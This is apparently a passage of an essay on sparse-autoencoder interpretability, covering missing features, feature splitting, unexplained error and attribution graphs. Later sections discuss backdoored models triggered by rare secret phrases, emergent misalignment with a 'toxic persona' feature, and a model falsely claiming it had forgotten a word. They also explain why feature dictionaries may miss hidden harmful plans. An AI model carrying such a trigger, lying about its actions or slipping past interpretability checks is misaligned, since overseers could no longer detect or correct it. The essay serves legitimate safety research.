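
Researchers can find features missing from a library by checking it against a list of things the model knows. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The team trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the model's middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Each explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average.

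Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but even the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. To check for a borough's feature, the researchers gave Sonnet the borough's name, took the five most active latents, and had Sonnet write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any explanation specifically mentioned the borough.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 of each. In their largest SAE, about 12 million latents were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens, and a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. The smaller SAEs showed the same relationship between the number of active latents and the frequency a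 concept needed. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with roughly a billion active latents to have an even chance of its own feature.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in Sonnet. They expected that finding the rest with the methods of the time would take much more computation than training Sonnet had.

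A dictionary can lack a feature for a concept and still capture the information about it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A researcher who searched the dictionary for New York City would find no feature for it, but the reconstruction could still contain everything the model needs to talk about it. This may be true of some of the boroughs, and it is another reason we can't work out the number of missing features from the variance.

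### More latents do not always mean more features

Feature splitting makes it doubtful that a dictionary with twice as many latents contains twice as many features. Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the mid-sized SAE had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones.

Michaud and colleagues model training as assigning each latent to wherever it reduces the total loss most. If every feature is either on or off, each needs only one latent, so N latents find the N most common features. But if a common feature is curved, like the circle of weekdays, extra latents can keep dividing it up, which leaves fewer for rarer features.

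Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls in proportion to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls in proportion to 1/n^β when it has n latents. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8, so ten times as many latents find only about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, a single curved feature was enough to cause problems, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

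Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. The problem may not arise in practice, since extra latents soon stopped helping on some of their artificial surfaces.

The type of SAE also matters. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that respond to a single word and its variants, which should be among the easiest features to recognise. These latents were 46 times as common in a set of SAEs for a Gemma model as in a set for a Llama model of similar size. The models themselves may explain part of this gap, but it would be risky to treat such a count as a property of either model.

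### The error that larger dictionaries don't remove

If the error consisted only of missing features, larger dictionaries should gradually eliminate it. Engels and colleagues tested this on two Gemma models and one Llama model. For each SAE, they looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the original activations:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

If the dictionary lacks a feature whose direction is roughly perpendicular to the others, a matrix such as B can extract the activation's component in that direction and return it as the predicted error. Missing features should therefore show up in the part of the error that B predicts. The part B can't predict, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, probably contains fewer of them.

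B predicted about half of the error on data it hadn't seen, though the share varied from 15% to 72% between SAEs. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as the SAEs got larger, as expected if larger SAEs were learning features that smaller ones missed. For a given number of active latents, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in these layers and fell somewhat in others.

If a dictionary explains 80% of the variance and B predicts half of the rest, a larger dictionary of the same kind might eventually capture the predictable 10%, but the other 10% would remain.

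Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. The differences are small, so the division between missing features and something else is less clear than it sounds.

The model apparently uses both parts of the error, so the nonlinear part is probably not just noise. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. A more thorough search for the right latents reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

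Encouragingly, large SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones, so researchers can use a small SAE to find, with little compute, where a large one will do badly. An unusually large error at a token shows where to look for what the dictionary leaves unexplained, much as an address locates an unnamed function in a binary, but the error doesn't come with any code to read.

Newer SAEs often explain more of the variance. Ognev, Gerasimov and their colleagues reached 83% and 90% in 2026, compared with 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. But they used far smaller models, so the higher figures are weak evidence of progress on large models.

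### Explaining one answer at a time

A dictionary for one layer shows what the network represents there but not how it reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace whole computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained 30 million features to replace the model's neurons, then drew attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output.

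For example, the researchers asked the model to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated the California features, it answered "Sacramento".

The features don't reproduce the neurons' output exactly, so each graph includes error nodes that make up the difference. Researchers can see how strongly an error node influences the answer, but they can't interpret the node. One error node can contain any number of missing features, so counting the nodes doesn't show how many features are missing. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given and don't explain why the model attended to particular tokens.

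Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so this isn't a coverage figure in the usual sense. They also say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

A study of how a language model writes rhyming poems shows why an incomplete graph is hard to interpret. Before the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and changing them changed the line. But the researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the features it used.

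If the dictionary contains all the features for harmful plans, their absence from a graph is good evidence that the model isn't secretly planning something harmful. If half of them are missing from the dictionary, the evidence is weak, and researchers don't know which situation they are in.

### Where would the dangerous part be?

Most of the code that shows a malware author's intent matches no library, so an analyst should look first at the functions that signature matching leaves unnamed.

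A network isn't divided into library code and the author's own code, as a binary is, but its dangerous behaviour could still depend on rare features, which dictionaries tend to miss. Suppose someone trains a model to write insecure code whenever it sees a particular phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, we shouldn't expect even a very large SAE to have a feature for that phrase.

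This may be easier to fix than it seems. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so they couldn't tell whether a feature had to be common in the model's data for the SAE to find it, or only in the SAE's. If only the SAE's data matters, researchers could train an SAE on text with many examples of the dangers that worry them. But they would have to think of those dangers first, and they wouldn't know the secret phrase to include.

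The danger could also come from an unusual combination of common features. A model might have one feature for a hospital's computer network, another for software vulnerabilities and another for urgency, each harmless in most texts. Twelve million features form about 72 trillion possible pairs, so nobody can check them all, even with a perfect label for every feature.

Some features that look dangerous may be ordinary entries in the library. Templeton and colleagues found features in Sonnet for deception, scam emails, biological weapons and "biding time". This didn't surprise them, because a model trained on many stories about betrayal should be able to represent betrayal. They were more interested in when such features become active.

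### Features of misaligned models

Research on emergent misalignment gives the best evidence that a feature behind dangerous behaviour can recur. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause by using an SAE to find latents that became more active after such fine-tuning. One of them, which they called the toxic persona feature, normally responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced such answers. Its activity also helped predict which fine-tuned models would be misaligned.

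The model already had this feature before it was trained on the insecure code, presumably because fiction and history are full of such characters. A library made from the original model could therefore have listed it. Such an entry would be more like an antivirus signature than a library signature, since a match would be a reason to look closer.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested whether different misaligned models represent misalignment in the same way. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on several kinds of bad advice. They then computed a single direction from one of the resulting models, the average difference in activations between its misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this direction from other misaligned versions greatly reduced their misaligned answers too, even in versions fine-tuned on different data.

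Not everything in these models was shared. One version learned its behaviour through nine very small additions to the original weights. Six contributed to misalignment in general, and two produced it mainly on the topic of the fine-tuning data.

The models were less independent than the word "convergent" in the title suggests. They all started from the same Qwen weights, so they inherited the same directions, and it is quite possible that fine-tuning only strengthened something already in the original. The result is encouraging for a library that covers one base model and its fine-tuned versions, but it is weak evidence that a separately trained model would have the same feature.

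### Can researchers set known features aside?

Researchers have limited attention, which is the argument for skipping known features as analysts skip known functions. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one of Ognev and colleagues' models, and 95% of its 10,776 shared latents still match their library entries. A researcher who skipped those would have about 540 left to examine. Skipping seems sensible for a feature that responds to plural nouns or closing brackets, since the researcher would probably learn little more by studying it again.

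The objection is that a model can use a familiar feature in an unfamiliar way. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal was one that responds to texts about drugs, credit card theft, violence and abuse. A library might correctly label this feature "harmful content", but the label wouldn't show that it helped the model refuse, and a feature with the same label could help another model comply.

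A harmless label can be misleading too. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, it falsely claimed that it had. A feature for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. Setting this feature to twice its normal maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget things. Someone looking for features related to dishonesty would probably have skipped this one because of its label.

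The toxic persona feature is a harder case. After the fine-tuning, it also became active when the model answered ordinary questions. It would presumably still respond to quotations from villains, so a test that used only the texts in its library entry would not detect the change.

Reverse engineers face the same problem with library functions, and their practice offers a good reply to this objection. They don't reread a known function's code, but they do read the places that call it to learn what the program uses it for. Similarly, a researcher could accept a feature's label from the library and then measure how often the feature is active in the new model's own answers. This would have worked for the toxic persona feature, which researchers noticed because its activity had increased.

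I think this reply is right about labels, but it works less well for networks than for binaries. A disassembler can list most of the places that call a function directly. A feature has no such list, because every later layer can read its direction, and some of what those layers do with it may be in the part that no dictionary explains. A feature could also be as active as before but lead to a different answer. To notice this, researchers would have to change the feature and observe the output on the right prompts. If the model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, its known features may look normal in every test.

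Even the measured effect of a feature depends partly on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues removed single-word features one at a time and checked whether the model became less likely to produce the word. On average it did in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer and SAE they tested. With one family of SAEs, though, other parts of the network made up for the loss 96% to 98% of the time, returning the word to no worse than twice its original rank among the model's predictions. Cho and colleagues suspect this is because of how those SAEs were trained. A library entry that records a feature's effect would therefore also have to record the type of SAE, and a researcher using another type would have to measure the effect again.
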